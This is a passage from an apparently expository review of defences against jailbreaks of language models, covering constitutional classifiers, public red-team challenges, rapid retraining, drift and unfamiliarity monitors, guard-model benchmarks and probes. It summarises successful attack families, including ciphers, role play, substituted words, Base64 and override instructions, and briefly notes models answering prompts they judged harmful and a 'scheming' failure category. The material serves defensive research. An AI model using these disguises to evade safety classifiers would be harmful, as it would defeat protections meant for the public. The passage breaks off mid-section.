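Another problem is that the held-out attempts may have been used to choose the thresholds. Sharma and colleagues tried many pairs of thresholds for the two classifiers and kept the pair that caught the most attempts in their jailbreak dataset. They allowed false positives to rise by at most 0.5 points on longer conversations with real users, with looser limits for single requests and for harmless requests that sound dangerous. The jailbreak dataset included the held-out attempts, and there is no mention in the main text or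 appendices of excluding them from this step.

The appendices instead recommend using an evaluation set of this kind for "hill climbing" (repeatedly adjusting a system to improve its score). They also recommend updating the constitution when evaluations reveal weaknesses. Choosing two thresholds probably raised the 95% figure only slightly, because adjusting two numbers cannot fit a system closely to thousands of attempts. Repeatedly revising the rules, transformations and training settings in response to the same evaluation could have raised it more.

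Anthropic's web page *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) ties the 95% to 10,000 generated attempts instead of the held-out ones. The paper's account seems more likely, because its appendix gives 96.7% for a set of that size. If that set included the held-out attempts, about 1.9% of the others got through, compared with 4.4% of the held-out ones. Unfamiliar disguises would then have more than doubled a low miss rate, though the comparison is rough because the two figures may not count successes in the same way. In another 1.2% of the larger set, the output classifier stopped the answer only after Claude had revealed harmful information.

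In May 2025, Anthropic introduced classifiers trained on synthetic data to protect its new model, Claude Opus 4. It relied on the held-out result when deciding how far to trust these defences. Its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) cites the result as evidence that defending against one category of jailbreak can also protect against entirely new ones.

In the company's tests before that release, the new classifiers blocked 99.7% of 10,000 attempts made by applying known transformations to 25 biology questions. They blocked 98.3% of a set of successful attacks that people had written against an early version of the system. The miss rate was nearly six times as high for the human-written attacks, although the two sets asked different questions. Neither test included attackers who could adapt to the new classifiers.

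### More data, larger models and more disguises

Sharma and colleagues also tested how model size and the amount of training data affected detection, while keeping false positives within fixed limits. They trained classifiers from Claude 3 Sonnet models of five sizes, and detection improved consistently with size. For input classifiers, the gap in detection between familiar and held-out attempts also shrank as the models grew. In a second experiment, they trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on different amounts of the data, and detection improved substantially with more data.

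In a third experiment, the researchers trained on about a quarter of the data and varied the number of transformations used in augmentation. Adding transformations generally improved detection. This is better evidence about new attacks than the 95%, because it links better detection to more variety in the training examples. Unlike adding signatures for known polymorphic engines, training on more kinds of disguise seems to have helped with disguises outside the training set, at least when the same team had designed both.

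A related experiment suggests that some of this ability came from the language model the classifier was built on. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues trained less compute-intensive input classifiers on an early version of the synthetic data, this time about biological weapons. For one classifier, they retrained only the last layer of a large Claude model. On a test that combined attacks written by people with generated attacks, some of which used unfamiliar transformations, it did about as well as a fully retrained model a quarter of its size.

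But the same classifier did much worse than that smaller model on examples like those it had trained on. Its loss on those examples was similar to that of far smaller models, which did badly on the test. A developer who compared the classifiers only on synthetic examples would therefore have underrated the larger one. Cunningham and colleagues think the larger model generalised better to unfamiliar inputs. It had presumably learned about ciphers, role play and chemistry from its original training text.

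### Two months of human attacks

Anthropic also invited 405 people to try to break a prototype that guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Of the 405, 183 were active, meaning they sent at least 15 requests and the classifiers blocked them at least three times. Sharma and colleagues estimated the total effort from usage logs and the participants' own reports of their hours. Their average estimate was 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417, so the usual description is "over 3,000 hours".

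Participants could earn up to $15,000 for finding one strategy that obtained answers to ten forbidden questions. An answer passed if it scored at least half as many points for technical detail as a typical unrestricted answer. Participants knew how the system was built, and after submitting a report they learned which answers had passed and could try once more.

None of the 113 reports passed on all ten questions, and nine passed on more than six. When the researchers instead required as much detail as an unrestricted answer, no report passed on more than five questions, and no participant passed on more than six across all their reports. Only four reports passed on the hardest question, compared with more than 30 on the easiest.

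The most successful participants reworded a question until it sounded harmless, or got the model to write very long answers that were likely to include some of the details on the grader's list. After reading examples, Sharma and colleagues judged that many of these answers would be much less useful to an attacker than their scores implied. None of the successful reports contained well-known universal jailbreaks, which work on unguarded models while asking openly for harmful content.

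This test was more realistic than the held-out set because the attackers adapted and their attacks did not come from a generator. The test's main weakness is that the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's public website. A filter that refused everything would have passed the same test, and no company could offer a service that refused so many harmless requests.

Sharma and colleagues later replayed a random tenth of the participants' requests against several versions of the system. A helpful-only model gave harmful answers to about 16% of them. This figure was low because participants had often changed the meaning of a question to get it past the classifiers. Claude's training to refuse reduced the share to 14%, adding the input classifier reduced it to 2%, and adding both classifiers reduced it to 0.5%. An improved version let through fewer still while refusing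 about 1.7% of ordinary traffic. But nobody had attacked the improved version, so the replay could not show how well it would resist people looking for its weaknesses.

### The public challenge of February 2025

From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic let anyone attack a version that guarded against questions about chemical weapons. Participants had to get the system to answer eight questions, one after another. According to Anthropic, 13,960 people tried, and 339 got past the first question. Together, those 339 spent an estimated 3,700 hours on it and held more than 300,000 conversations.

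Nobody passed all eight questions in the first five days. Four participants did so in the last two days, and Anthropic judged that one of them, a team of two people, had found a universal jailbreak. A second participant's method was borderline, because it required feeding the model part of one answer and making substantial changes for some questions. Neither of the other two used a single method that worked on all the questions. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000.

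In its May report, Anthropic estimated that the four had each needed at least 33 hours and had averaged 50. Even after finding an effective strategy and passing seven questions, participants needed at least three more hours to pass the eighth. The jailbroken answers were usually less detailed than those of an unrestricted model, although their average score was slightly higher on one of the eight questions. Participants had no reason to improve an answer that had already passed, so the scores do not show how much information they could have obtained.

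The challenge was in some ways easier than a real attack. An automatic grader told participants whether an answer was good enough, while a real attacker would have to carry out the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in normal use it could update them once it noticed a successful method.

The most successful methods included ciphers, role play, replacing dangerous words with harmless ones, and inserting instructions meant to override the system's own. At least the first three were familiar, since the constitution for the early biological-weapons data restricted teaching the model new ciphers, and the input classifier's instructions mention both fictional role play and substituted words. Participants seem to have succeeded largely by using feedback to refine new variants and combinations of attacks from known families. A test on unseen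 families would not necessarily have revealed this weakness.

Substituted words were especially hard to catch because the output classifier did not see the request. If a user and Claude agree to call a chemical by an innocent name, the answer alone may look harmless. In January 2026, Anthropic identified disguised answers as one of two broad classes of attack that still worked, and replaced the separate classifiers with a redesigned system.

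### One family of models

These experiments do not show how much the choice of generator mattered. Cunningham and colleagues state that Claude 3.5 models wrote all of the roughly 70,000 prompts in the early version of their dataset. The main classifiers were fine-tuned from Claude 3.5 models, the model they guarded was also Claude 3.5, and Claude models helped grade the results.

The output classifier's task may have been easier because it was trained on harmful answers from one Claude model and tested on answers from another, which probably had similar vocabulary and organisation. Anthropic keeps this advantage in actual use, since it guards its own models. A developer that used Claude's examples to protect a different company's model might not have it.

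Using one family of models could also hide a weakness. Language models rewrote some of the requests in both the training and test sets. If Claude did both, the two sets may have shared patterns of phrasing that a human attacker would not use. The human attacks avoided this problem, but every classifier the participants faced was trained on data from the same family of models, so the results could not be compared with those from another generator.

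Sharma and colleagues varied the size of the classifier, the amount of data and the number of transformations, but they report no experiment that varied the model that writes the training examples. A direct comparison of such models would keep the constitution, the transformations, the number of examples and the underlying classifier the same, and test each resulting classifier on attacks that none of the models had written.

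## Late 2024 to 2026: retraining as new attacks appear

A classifier may not need to recognise every new attack family in advance if its developer can update it soon after the first attacks. Antivirus companies worked this way for decades, sending customers new signatures as samples arrived. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) proposed the same approach for jailbreaks in *Rapid Response*. They noted that people had publicly broken even strong fixed defences within hours of release, and argued that developers should focus on spotting new jailbreaks and blocking them quickly.

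### From one example to a thousand

Peng and colleagues tested six attack families. In one, a language model gradually steers the conversation towards a forbidden subject. In another, the attacker writes the request in a cipher. The defender saw as few as one successful attack from each family. A language model then summarised that attack's method and applied it to other harmful requests, making 1,000 attempts per family. The researchers used these new attacks to retrain Llama Guard 2, a guard model from Meta that screened requests to three chat models.

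With one observed example per family, retraining cut the success rate of further attacks of the same form by 99.6% on average, and that of altered variants by 93.6%. In the cipher family, for instance, the observed attacks used a Caesar cipher or numeric character codes, and the altered ones used Morse code. The altered attacks all belonged to the six families in the retraining data, although Peng and colleagues call them "out-of-distribution". The researchers tested no seventh family, so the experiment does not measure how well retraining works against new families.

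They also tried a method much closer to signatures, in which a language model wrote search patterns with wildcards that matched the observed and generated attacks but not a set of harmless prompts. These patterns cut the success rate of attacks of the same form more than fifteenfold, but they lost much more of their effect on altered variants than the retrained guard model did.

Much of the improvement came from the generated examples. When the researchers retrained the guard model on repeated copies of the observed attacks alone, 12% of the test attacks succeeded. With 1,000 generation attempts per family, about 1.3% succeeded, even though many of the generator's attempts failed. In one case, the generator was supposed to write a request for bomb-making instructions but instead wrote a question about how to build a community warning device from household items.

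Retraining hardly increased refusals of harmless queries. The test may understate the increase, because the harmless training examples and the harmless test queries came from the same collection of chatbot conversations.

In May 2025 Anthropic said that one of its ways of fixing a jailbreak was to generate synthetic attacks that resemble it and train a new classifier on them. Anthropic estimated that it could often adjust its classifiers within 1 to 10 days, but that fixing a deeper weakness might take weeks or months.

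### Ten months of jailbreaks

Piet and colleagues studied how quickly a detector goes out of date. They assembled 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless queries from real chatbot users, dated from February to December 2023. They collected about 900 of the jailbreaks from online forums and prompt-sharing sites and checked them by hand. They simulated the other 3,000 from 76 prompts on JailbreakChat, a website where users voted for the jailbreaks that worked. For each day, they drew ten prompts, favouring those with the most or fastest-rising votes, and combined them with different harmful requests.

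A detector trained on the first month and then left unchanged missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. This drift was much milder than that of the Android malware detectors of the previous decade.

Piet and colleagues then tried self-training, which needs no further human labels. Each week the current detector labelled that week's prompts, and the researchers trained a new detector on everything labelled so far. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, this cut the share of missed jailbreaks from about 4% to 0.3%. Retraining on correct labels for every prompt did no better.

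The chatbot about detective novels illustrates why this works when attacks change slowly. Suppose its classifier has been trained only on the proofreader story. When readers start claiming to be the author's translator, their requests still resemble the old ones, so the classifier labels them harmful. The next week's classifier learns the translator wording, which helps it recognise a reader who claims to be a film producer and to need the ending for a script. But if a reader asks for the murderer's name one letter at a time, the classifier may label the request harmless. If it does, retraining teaches the next classifier to label such requests harmless too.

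Self-training therefore depends on a good first detector. The table shows the share of jailbreaks detected for different starting amounts of human-labelled data.

| Human-labelled data at the start | False positive rate | No retraining | Weekly, own labels | Weekly, correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 1% | 98.0% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| One month | 0.3% | 96.9% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| One week | 1% | 98.0% | 97.5% | 99.8% |
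| One week | 0.3% | 95.5% | 97.3% | 99.8% |

With one week of labels, self-training helped at the stricter threshold but did half a point worse than no retraining at the looser one. Piet and colleagues ran most of these comparisons only once, so that loss may be due to chance. Chance is a less likely explanation for the gap of more than two points between self-training and retraining on correct labels. The self-trained detector also could not reach a false positive rate of 0.1%.

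With a month of initial labels, retraining on only the least certain half of each week's prompts also reduced detection, from 99.8% to 97.8% at a 1% false positive rate. Developers of malware detectors had benefited from selecting uncertain files, but analysts labeled those files. A detector that labels its own uncertain cases probably adds its worst mistakes to the training data.

### Testing what a prompt does

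For abrupt changes, Piet and colleagues built a separate monitor that tests a prompt's effect on a language model, much as antivirus emulators tested a program by running it. When a moderation filter finds that the chatbot has given a harmful answer, a language model separates the disguise from the harmful request. The monitor then puts ten other harmful requests, each about a different kind of harm, into the same disguise and sends them to a small test model. If the answers cover at least five kinds of harm, the monitor reports a jailbreak.

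The researchers tried both systems on two kinds of attack that were not in their dataset, GCG and AutoDAN. In both, a program searches for text that makes a model comply. The table covers only attacks that got a harmful answer.

| Unseen attack | Caught by the self-trained detector | Caught by the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | 14% | 79% |
| AutoDAN | 10% | 51% |

If these attacks had started to appear in the weekly data, self-training would probably have added most of them to the harmless examples.

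On the main dataset the monitor did worse than the detector, missing 4.1% of successful jailbreaks at a 1% false positive rate. It also misses disguises written for a single request, because those disguises fail when the monitor substitutes a different request. Piet and colleagues suggest using the monitor to flag possible new attacks for analysts, who could then add examples to the detector's training data. The monitor starts only after the chatbot has answered, so it cannot protect against the first use of an attack.

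The low miss rates apply only to jailbreaks that were written by people, fit in a single message, and work with many harmful requests. Piet and colleagues also assumed that attackers did not adapt to the detector. The simulation may have made drift look slower than it is, because the same 76 prompts kept returning with new requests attached. An adaptive attacker could write a new prompt as soon as the detector blocked the old one.

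### A guard model updated for each threat

The Chinese security company Sangfor has used a faster version of human-guided retraining since April 2026. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company updates a small guard model that screens its customers' traffic. When staff confirm a new threat, they write a description of it and supply at least 30 examples. Language models turn these into about 4,000 training samples, half harmful and half harmless.

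If the threat is a new disguise, the language models derive rewriting rules from the examples and apply them to requests from a pool of more than 100,000, which staff had collected from customer traffic and internal attack exercises. They also apply the rules to harmless requests, so that the guard model does not learn to block the disguise itself. If the threat is a new harmful subject, the language models write new requests about it, along with harmless ones that use similar vocabulary. The training data is only partly synthetic, because people supplied the first examples and the pool.

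The system keeps every sample that the current guard model misjudges or is unsure about, plus some easy ones, and trains a new guard model on these and all the data from earlier rounds. The process takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of staff time, whereas manual updates had taken 40 to 90 hours. Between April and June 2026 the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. The exception was an attack in a language with little training data, in which the generators wrote poor examples.

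Ming and colleagues tracked six of the threats through six successive updates. The table gives F1 scores on traffic involving each threat, in the order Sangfor dealt with them.

| Threat | Original guard model | Just before its own update | Just after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests in classical Chinese | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.97 |
| False claims about territory | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.99 |
| Dangerous safety advice | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.99 |
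| Help with gambling | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.99 |
| Role play | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.98 |
| Requests written as equations | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.97 |

Each update nearly solved the problem it addressed, and the improvements lasted through the later rounds. Updates for other threats helped far less. Five of them raised F1 on requests written as equations by only 0.11, and the update for that threat then added 0.28. Scores before the updates were low partly because Ming and colleagues drew the tests largely from traffic that the deployed guard model had misjudged.

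The updates also lowered some scores. After the gambling update, F1 on a general moderation test was 0.74, compared with 0.77 for the original guard model, though it later recovered. In the role-play round, an extra training stage raised F1 on role play from 0.93 to 0.98 but lowered it from 0.73 to 0.69 on equations, which the guard model had not yet trained on.

Sangfor's rule for releasing an update requires an F1 of at least 0.95 on the new threat and a drop of no more than 0.05 on any earlier one. A guard model could meet both conditions while becoming worse at detecting attack families that nobody has yet reported.

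### Flagging what looks unfamiliar

Developers have to find new attacks before they can retrain on them. In *AdaptiveGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) proposed retraining whenever a detector finds an input that looks unlike the training data. They first tested a fixed guard model, Meta's Llama Guard, on 100 plainly harmful requests. It caught 72% of them, but only 20% when an attacker hid the same requests in program code and 12% when the attacker encoded them in Base64, which rewrites text as a string of letters and digits.

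Ming and colleagues' detector of unfamiliar inputs scored an F1 of 0.96 on jailbreaks, but its training had included jailbreaks as examples of unfamiliar inputs. When they tested the system on their six threats, the detector flagged neither the false territorial claims nor the dangerous safety advice, so it triggered no retraining. Both read like ordinary text despite their harmful content.

In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) combined such a detector with a guard model to flag conversations. They trained their own guard models because a commercial one might already have been trained on any attack they chose. A language model wrote the harmful and safe answers in the training data, responding to prompts from an existing collection. The researchers excluded seven kinds of failure from this data,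 including jailbreaks, scheming by the model and insecure code.

They tested four ways of measuring unfamiliarity and got their best results for the guard model shown below by combining two of them. One was perplexity, which is high when a language model trained on safe conversations finds the text hard to predict. The other was the Mahalanobis distance between a conversation's internal activations, h, and those of the safe training conversations:

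d = √[(h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)]

Here μ is the average of the safe activations and Σ is their covariance, which measures how much they vary and in which directions. With a single measurement, d is the number of standard deviations from the average. If safe conversations average 10 with a standard deviation of 2, a conversation at 16 has a distance of 3. Feng and colleagues added the unfamiliarity score to the guard's score, and gave the unfamiliarity score as much weight as they could without reducing detection of familiar harmful conversations.

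The table shows results for one guard model, with a threshold that flagged 1% of familiar safe conversations.

| Conversations flagged | Guard model alone | With both unfamiliarity scores |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar harmful conversations | 90.8% | 91.1% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 70.0% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 51.4% |
| Hidden use of software tools | 2.8% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| Average of all seven unseen failures | 31.3% | 39.2% |
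| Harmless conversations in Swahili | 0.0% | 97.8% |

The gain on jailbreaks was large. In another family of models, adding both scores to a guard with 1.5 billion parameters raised its average on the unseen failures to 29.9%. A guard about 20 times larger averaged 28.5% without the scores. But the combined system still missed nearly all the insecure code and hidden tool use. It also flagged almost every harmless conversation in Swahili, a language missing from the guard's safety training data.

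Such false alarms could overwhelm reviewers. If a service handled a million exchanges a day and 1% were harmless but as unfamiliar as these, the system would flag about 9,800 of them. Once developers recognise a new kind of harmless traffic, they can add examples of it to the training data. With the Mahalanobis distance alone, adding 20 Swahili conversations cut the false-alarm rate on that language from 98.4% to 7.6% without reducing the average detection rate for harmful conversations. But each new kind of harmless traffic would need its own examples, and until developers add them, an attacker's unfamiliar prompt may be mixed in with thousands of harmless ones.

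Feng and colleagues also tested whether more varied training data would make the detector unnecessary. They trained guards on six of the unseen failures and tested them on the seventh. They also trained separate guards on one extra failure each and counted a conversation as detected if any of these guards flagged it. Compared with the separate guards, those trained on all six did considerably better on scheming and hidden tool use, but about as well on most failures. Sharma and colleagues had seen more consistent benefits from adding disguises, but all their disguises concealed requests about chemical weapons, whereas these failures had little in common.

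A different approach is to train a second model to predict when the guard model is wrong. *CorrectGuard* (2026) tests this on datasets the second model was not trained on. Two of its three methods were more accurate than simply trusting the guard model on 11 of 13 datasets, but the benefit generally shrank as the guard model became more accurate.

### First victims and unnoticed attacks

Even a quick update comes after the first successful attacks. Sangfor's updates take 16 to 24 hours from when staff confirm a threat, about as long as the 12 to 24 hours in which newly repackaged malware used to get past antivirus products. Ming and colleagues do not report how long attacks had been getting through before staff confirmed them. Sangfor's automatic search for new harmful subjects also requires at least 30 similar conversations. Antivirus software could sometimes clean an infected computer afterwards,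 but retraining a classifier cannot undo an answer that a chatbot has already given.

Whether retraining after an attack appears is fast enough depends on the harm. Peng and colleagues accept that rapid updates may be inadequate when a single answer can cause serious damage. Anthropic expects that a novice would need dozens of answers over weeks or months to build one of the weapons its classifiers guard against, so an update within 1 to 10 days could interrupt the project. But Anthropic acknowledges that its protection is weaker where a little guidance is enough, and that it cannot be confident how likely such cases are.

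Noticing a new attack may be harder than responding to it. The owner of an infected computer has a reason to send the file to an antivirus company, but someone who jailbreaks a chatbot has good reason to keep quiet. Peng and colleagues assume that developers can find successful jailbreaks by examining answers afterwards. Anthropic looks for them with slower, more powerful classifiers, offers rewards of up to $26,000 for reports, and pays outside companies to watch forums and black markets. The slower classifiers can still miss a new family of attacks if their training data has the same gaps as that of the faster ones.

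*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) cites evidence that a small shift in a model's internal representations can ruin a safety classifier's accuracy while its confidence stays high, so the classifier's own scores may not reveal the failure. The paper proposes statistical tests that raise an alarm when the classifier's outputs start to change, but an attacker who sends only a few prompts a day would barely alter those outputs.

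*Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)*, an essay on the economics of jailbreaking, argues that attackers may also save good jailbreaks for more capable models, partly because developers strengthen their safeguards after discovering an attack. It compares this to stockpiling software flaws unknown to the vendor. A developer has no examples of a jailbreak that nobody has used, so the classifier must recognise its first use from what it has learned about other attacks.

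## 2025 and 2026: tests that hold out whole attack families or datasets

Researchers can simulate a new kind of jailbreak by removing one kind of attack from a classifier's training data and using it only for the test. Several groups did this in 2025 and 2026, and their results seem to conflict. Detectors that looked almost perfect on familiar sources were much less accurate on new ones, but two methods that alter the chatbot itself still blocked most attacks from families absent from their training.

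### Leaving out one dataset at a time

Fomin collected 18 public datasets containing about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The malicious ones included plain harmful requests, jailbreaks, attempts to extract a password, and prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material that a model reads for its user, such as an e-mail. Fomin trained linear probes, which classify a prompt by a weighted sum of a model's activations, to separate malicious prompts from harmless ones.

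Ordinary cross-validation splits the prompts at random, so every dataset supplies both training and test prompts. In leave-one-dataset-out testing, a researcher trains the classifier on all the datasets but one, tests it on that one, and repeats this for each dataset. The table compares the two methods.

| Language model whose activations the probe read | AUC, ordinary cross-validation | AUC, tested dataset left out |
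|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

Fomin puts the gaps at 8.0 to 16.5 points. Each figure in the last column combines scores from 17 separately trained probes (two of the datasets were merged). A score of 0.6 from one probe may not mean the same as 0.6 from another, so combining them may have exaggerated the loss.

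Accuracy on individual datasets, which avoids that problem, also fell. Leaving a dataset out of training lowered the Llama probe's accuracy by 1.2 to 25.4 points on the six datasets that came with their own test sets. The loss was also hard to predict across language models. On InjecAgent, a collection of injections hidden in the output of software tools, the probe caught 98.9% of attacks using Llama's activations but none using those of the smallest Qwen model.

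False alarms also rose. When Fomin left Enron, a collection of ordinary office e-mails, out of the training data, the Llama probe flagged 17.4% of those e-mails. Most of the e-mails still in the training data contained attacks, so the probe had probably learned to flag text that looked like an e-mail.

### Measuring what a probe relies on

A second classifier, trained to identify the dataset a prompt came from, was right 96.6% of the time. Eleven of the 17 datasets were entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so a probe that could identify one of these datasets could also label its prompts correctly.

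To find out which parts of the probe depended on particular datasets, Fomin used a sparse autoencoder. This tool re-expresses a model's activations as a very large number of features, only a few of which are active at once. Ideally each feature stands for one recognisable idea. Fomin gave each feature a retention score:

r_j = the lowest value, over all datasets i, of w_j^(−i) / w_j

Here w_j is the weight of feature j when the classifier trains on all the datasets, and w_j^(−i) is its weight when dataset i is left out. An invented example with three datasets shows how the score works.

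| Invented feature | Weight with all data | Without A | Without B | Without C | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the model to ignore its rules | 2.0 | 1.8 | 2.1 | 1.9 | 0.90 |
| Begins with a subject line | 2.0 | 2.1 | 0.1 | 1.9 | 0.05 |

The second feature gets its weight from dataset B, which might be a collection of malicious e-mails, so it would help little against attacks from other sources. In the full classifier, though, it looks as useful as the first.

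Fomin called a feature a shortcut if its retention was below 0.5. Of the 50 most heavily weighted features, 14 were shortcuts for Llama and 22 were for Gemma. The count depends on this arbitrary cut-off. The share of features counted as shortcuts was 14% with a cut-off of 0.3 and 56% with a cut-off of 0.7. Removing the 14 shortcuts from the Llama classifier changed its AUC by only 0.1 points, because other features compensated for them. Fomin therefore does not claim that the shortcuts cause the gap.

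Seven standard remedies also failed to close the gap. They included giving small datasets more weight, balancing the classes, and penalising the classifier whenever its internal representation revealed which dataset a prompt came from. Their effects on accuracy ranged from a loss of 1.75 points to a gain of 0.7. The worst deleted the 16 directions in the activations that best identified the dataset. This raised accuracy on one collection of e-mail attacks by 21.4 points but lowered it on InjecAgent by 34.4. The same directions apparently encoded both a prompt's source and its intent, so Fomin could not remove one without damaging the other.

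### Leaving out a whole category

A new dataset may not contain a new attack family, so Fomin also held out whole categories of prompt. The AUC for Llama fell by a further 2.8 points, to about 0.88. The table shows the accuracy for each malicious category.

| Category tested | One dataset left out | Whole category left out |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 71.1% | 44.6% |
| Jailbreaks | 70.8% | 69.8% |
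| Prompt injections | 62.3% | 61.6% |

The small loss on jailbreaks is weak evidence of generalisation to unseen attack families, because the category contained only two datasets and several mixed collections that also included jailbreaks seem to have stayed in training. The figure for plain requests is more informative. A probe trained mostly on disguised attacks and injections missed more than half of the undisguised harmful requests.

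### Guard models and 145 new prompts

Developers of guard models usually report results on public test sets, which may also be in the training data. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten guard models on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 written for the study. Many of the new prompts placed a request in a professional setting, such as academic research or a company's security review. The table gives results for five of the models. The last column covers harmless prompts from both sets.

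| Guard model | Accuracy, public prompts | Accuracy, new prompts | Harmless prompts allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 91.2% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 91.8% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 88.0% |
| LlamaGuard-3-1B | 60.9% | 51.0% | 64.1% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 65.7% |

Young concludes that the last model, a Granite model, generalised best because it lost only 6.5 points. But it had little accuracy to lose, since it caught about half of the harmful prompts in either set and did not allow a third of the harmless ones. Tossing a coin would score about 50% on both sets and lose nothing, so a small drop is worth having only if the starting score is high.

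The two sets also differed in how many harmless prompts they contained, about 500 in the public set and 10 in the new one. A guard model that rarely flagged anything would therefore score lower on the new set even if it recognized harmful prompts equally well in both. But Qwen3Guard's overall results imply that it also caught a smaller share of the harmful prompts, about a third of the new ones compared with about 90% of the public ones. The small sample adds an uncertainty of about 8 points, too little to explain the 57-point drop.

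A more serious objection is that the new prompts may also be harder to detect. Many public prompts are open requests for something harmful, while Young wrote the new ones in styles that seemed likely to succeed. A guard model might therefore detect more of the public prompts even if it had never seen any of them. To separate novelty from difficulty, a tester would need new and public prompts that are equally blunt or equally subtle.

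Some of the labels are also open to dispute. One of the new prompts labelled harmful is "What security mechanisms protect against social engineering?", which a company's security officer might well ask. In another, someone who claims to work for a supplier asks how to get access to the supplier database. A guard model that sees only the prompt is not clearly wrong to allow either question. The labellers agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.89 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). That suggests they applied the same standard, but the guard models' developers may have used a different one.

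The study therefore gives good reason to distrust scores on public collections, but it cannot show how much of the 57-point drop came from unfamiliar attack families.

### Predicting whether a jailbreak will work

Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, controlled for subject matter more carefully by applying 35 attack methods to the same 300 harmful requests. They sent the resulting prompts to five chat models, then trained probes to predict whether a jailbreak would succeed from the model's activations before it wrote anything.

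When the training data included every jailbreak method, the probes were right at least 70% of the time on all five models and more than 80% on three. For each of the ten most successful methods, the researchers then trained probes without that method and tested them on it. Average accuracy ranged from 41% to 79%, depending on the chat model and the type of probe. It was above 70% only on Ministral, which had no safety fine-tuning. Kirch and colleagues conclude that different jailbreaks exploit different features of a prompt, though they allow that there may be a shared feature their probes could not find.

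The averages may have fallen below 50%, the level expected from guessing, partly because of how often each method worked. Half of the training prompts had succeeded, while each held-out test apparently contained all 300 attempts with one method. On the Gemma model, even the best method succeeded about 35% of the time. A probe that predicted success too often would therefore score badly even if it ranked the prompts well. Reporting the AUC for each method would have shown how well the probe ranked them.

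More importantly, these probes predicted whether a jailbreak would succeed, not whether a request was harmful. Every prompt in the experiment contained a harmful request, and a filter should flag them all, whether or not they would have worked. In the detective-novel example, the publisher wants to catch every reader who poses as a proofreader, including those the chatbot would have turned away. Jailbreaks might well work in different ways and still share a recognisable purpose. The experiment is therefore strong evidence against a single internal sign that a model is about to comply, but only weak evidence about harmful-content classifiers.

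### Specialised filters against general models

If a filter fails on new attacks because it lacks knowledge of language and the world, a more capable general model should do better. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* (2025), a study by the French AI safety centre CeSIA, compares five specialised filters, including Meta's Prompt Guard and Protect AI's LLM Guard, with general models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5. The researchers simply asked each general model to classify a prompt as harmful or benign.

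The test set had 990 direct prompts, split equally among harmless, borderline and harmful, and more than 5,000 disguised versions. The disguises were stories, attacks that another language model wrote and refined, and changes to the text such as Base64. Every general model outscored every specialised filter.

Some filters had learned what jailbreaks look like but not what makes a request harmful. They flagged a request for a hot chocolate recipe if it came inside a jailbreak template, but often missed a direct question about how to build a bomb. LLM Guard did well against some elaborately disguised requests but caught nothing written in Base64.

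Half of the score was for allowing direct harmless prompts, a quarter for catching direct harmful prompts, and a quarter for catching disguised harmful ones. Harmless prompts inside jailbreak templates didn't count, so the filters came last even without a penalty for the hot chocolate error.

The comparison also disadvantaged the specialised products because some of them are meant to detect jailbreaks, not harmful subjects. Fomin found the same division in a detector from Protect AI, which caught 73.6% of jailbreaks and none of the plain harmful requests. The CeSIA researchers answer that a real chatbot receives both. But they did not know what data any of the systems had been trained on, so they could not tell which attacks were new to which system. The general models' training data presumably included text about Base64 and many well-known jailbreaks. The tests date from January and February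 2025, and both kinds of system have changed since.

Fomin tested Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small general model, as a judge. It caught 85.8% of plain harmful requests and 60.0% of jailbreaks but only 7.1% of prompt injections, with a false positive rate of 4.4%. In a smaller test of four wordings of the instruction, the model detected between 11% and 93% of injections, depending on the wording. The version that reached 93% told the model to act as a security analyst, and it also flagged 18.9% of harmless prompts.

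In *The bitter lesson of misuse detection*, models often answered questions that they had classified as harmful. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's verdict on a prompt did not match its behaviour about 30% of the time, and Mistral Large's did not match more than half the time. If a model can already recognise harm, its developer may be able to improve its refusals with very little training.

### A defence trained on 15 plain requests

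Two defences published in 2026 seem to have benefited from this. Both change the targeted chatbot so that it refuses more often, and neither is a harmful-content classifier.

*AttentionSwitch* (Obidov, Yu and colleagues, 2026) adjusts some of the chatbot's attention heads, the components that combine information from different parts of the text, without changing the chatbot's weights. The method selects 20% of the heads and multiplies each one's output by a factor between 0.2 and 5, which it recalculates for every token of the prompt. During training, it learns which heads to select and, at the same time, how to set their factors.

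They trained the method on 15 harmful and 15 harmless prompts. In the main experiment, the harmful prompts came from three families: plain requests, jailbreaks written by people, and token strings generated automatically by GCG. Averaged over five chat models, the defended chatbots rejected 96.6% of 2,115 test attacks, most of them from six other families. In a second experiment, all 15 harmful prompts were plain requests, and the defended chatbots still rejected 96.4%. The table breaks down the results of the second experiment.

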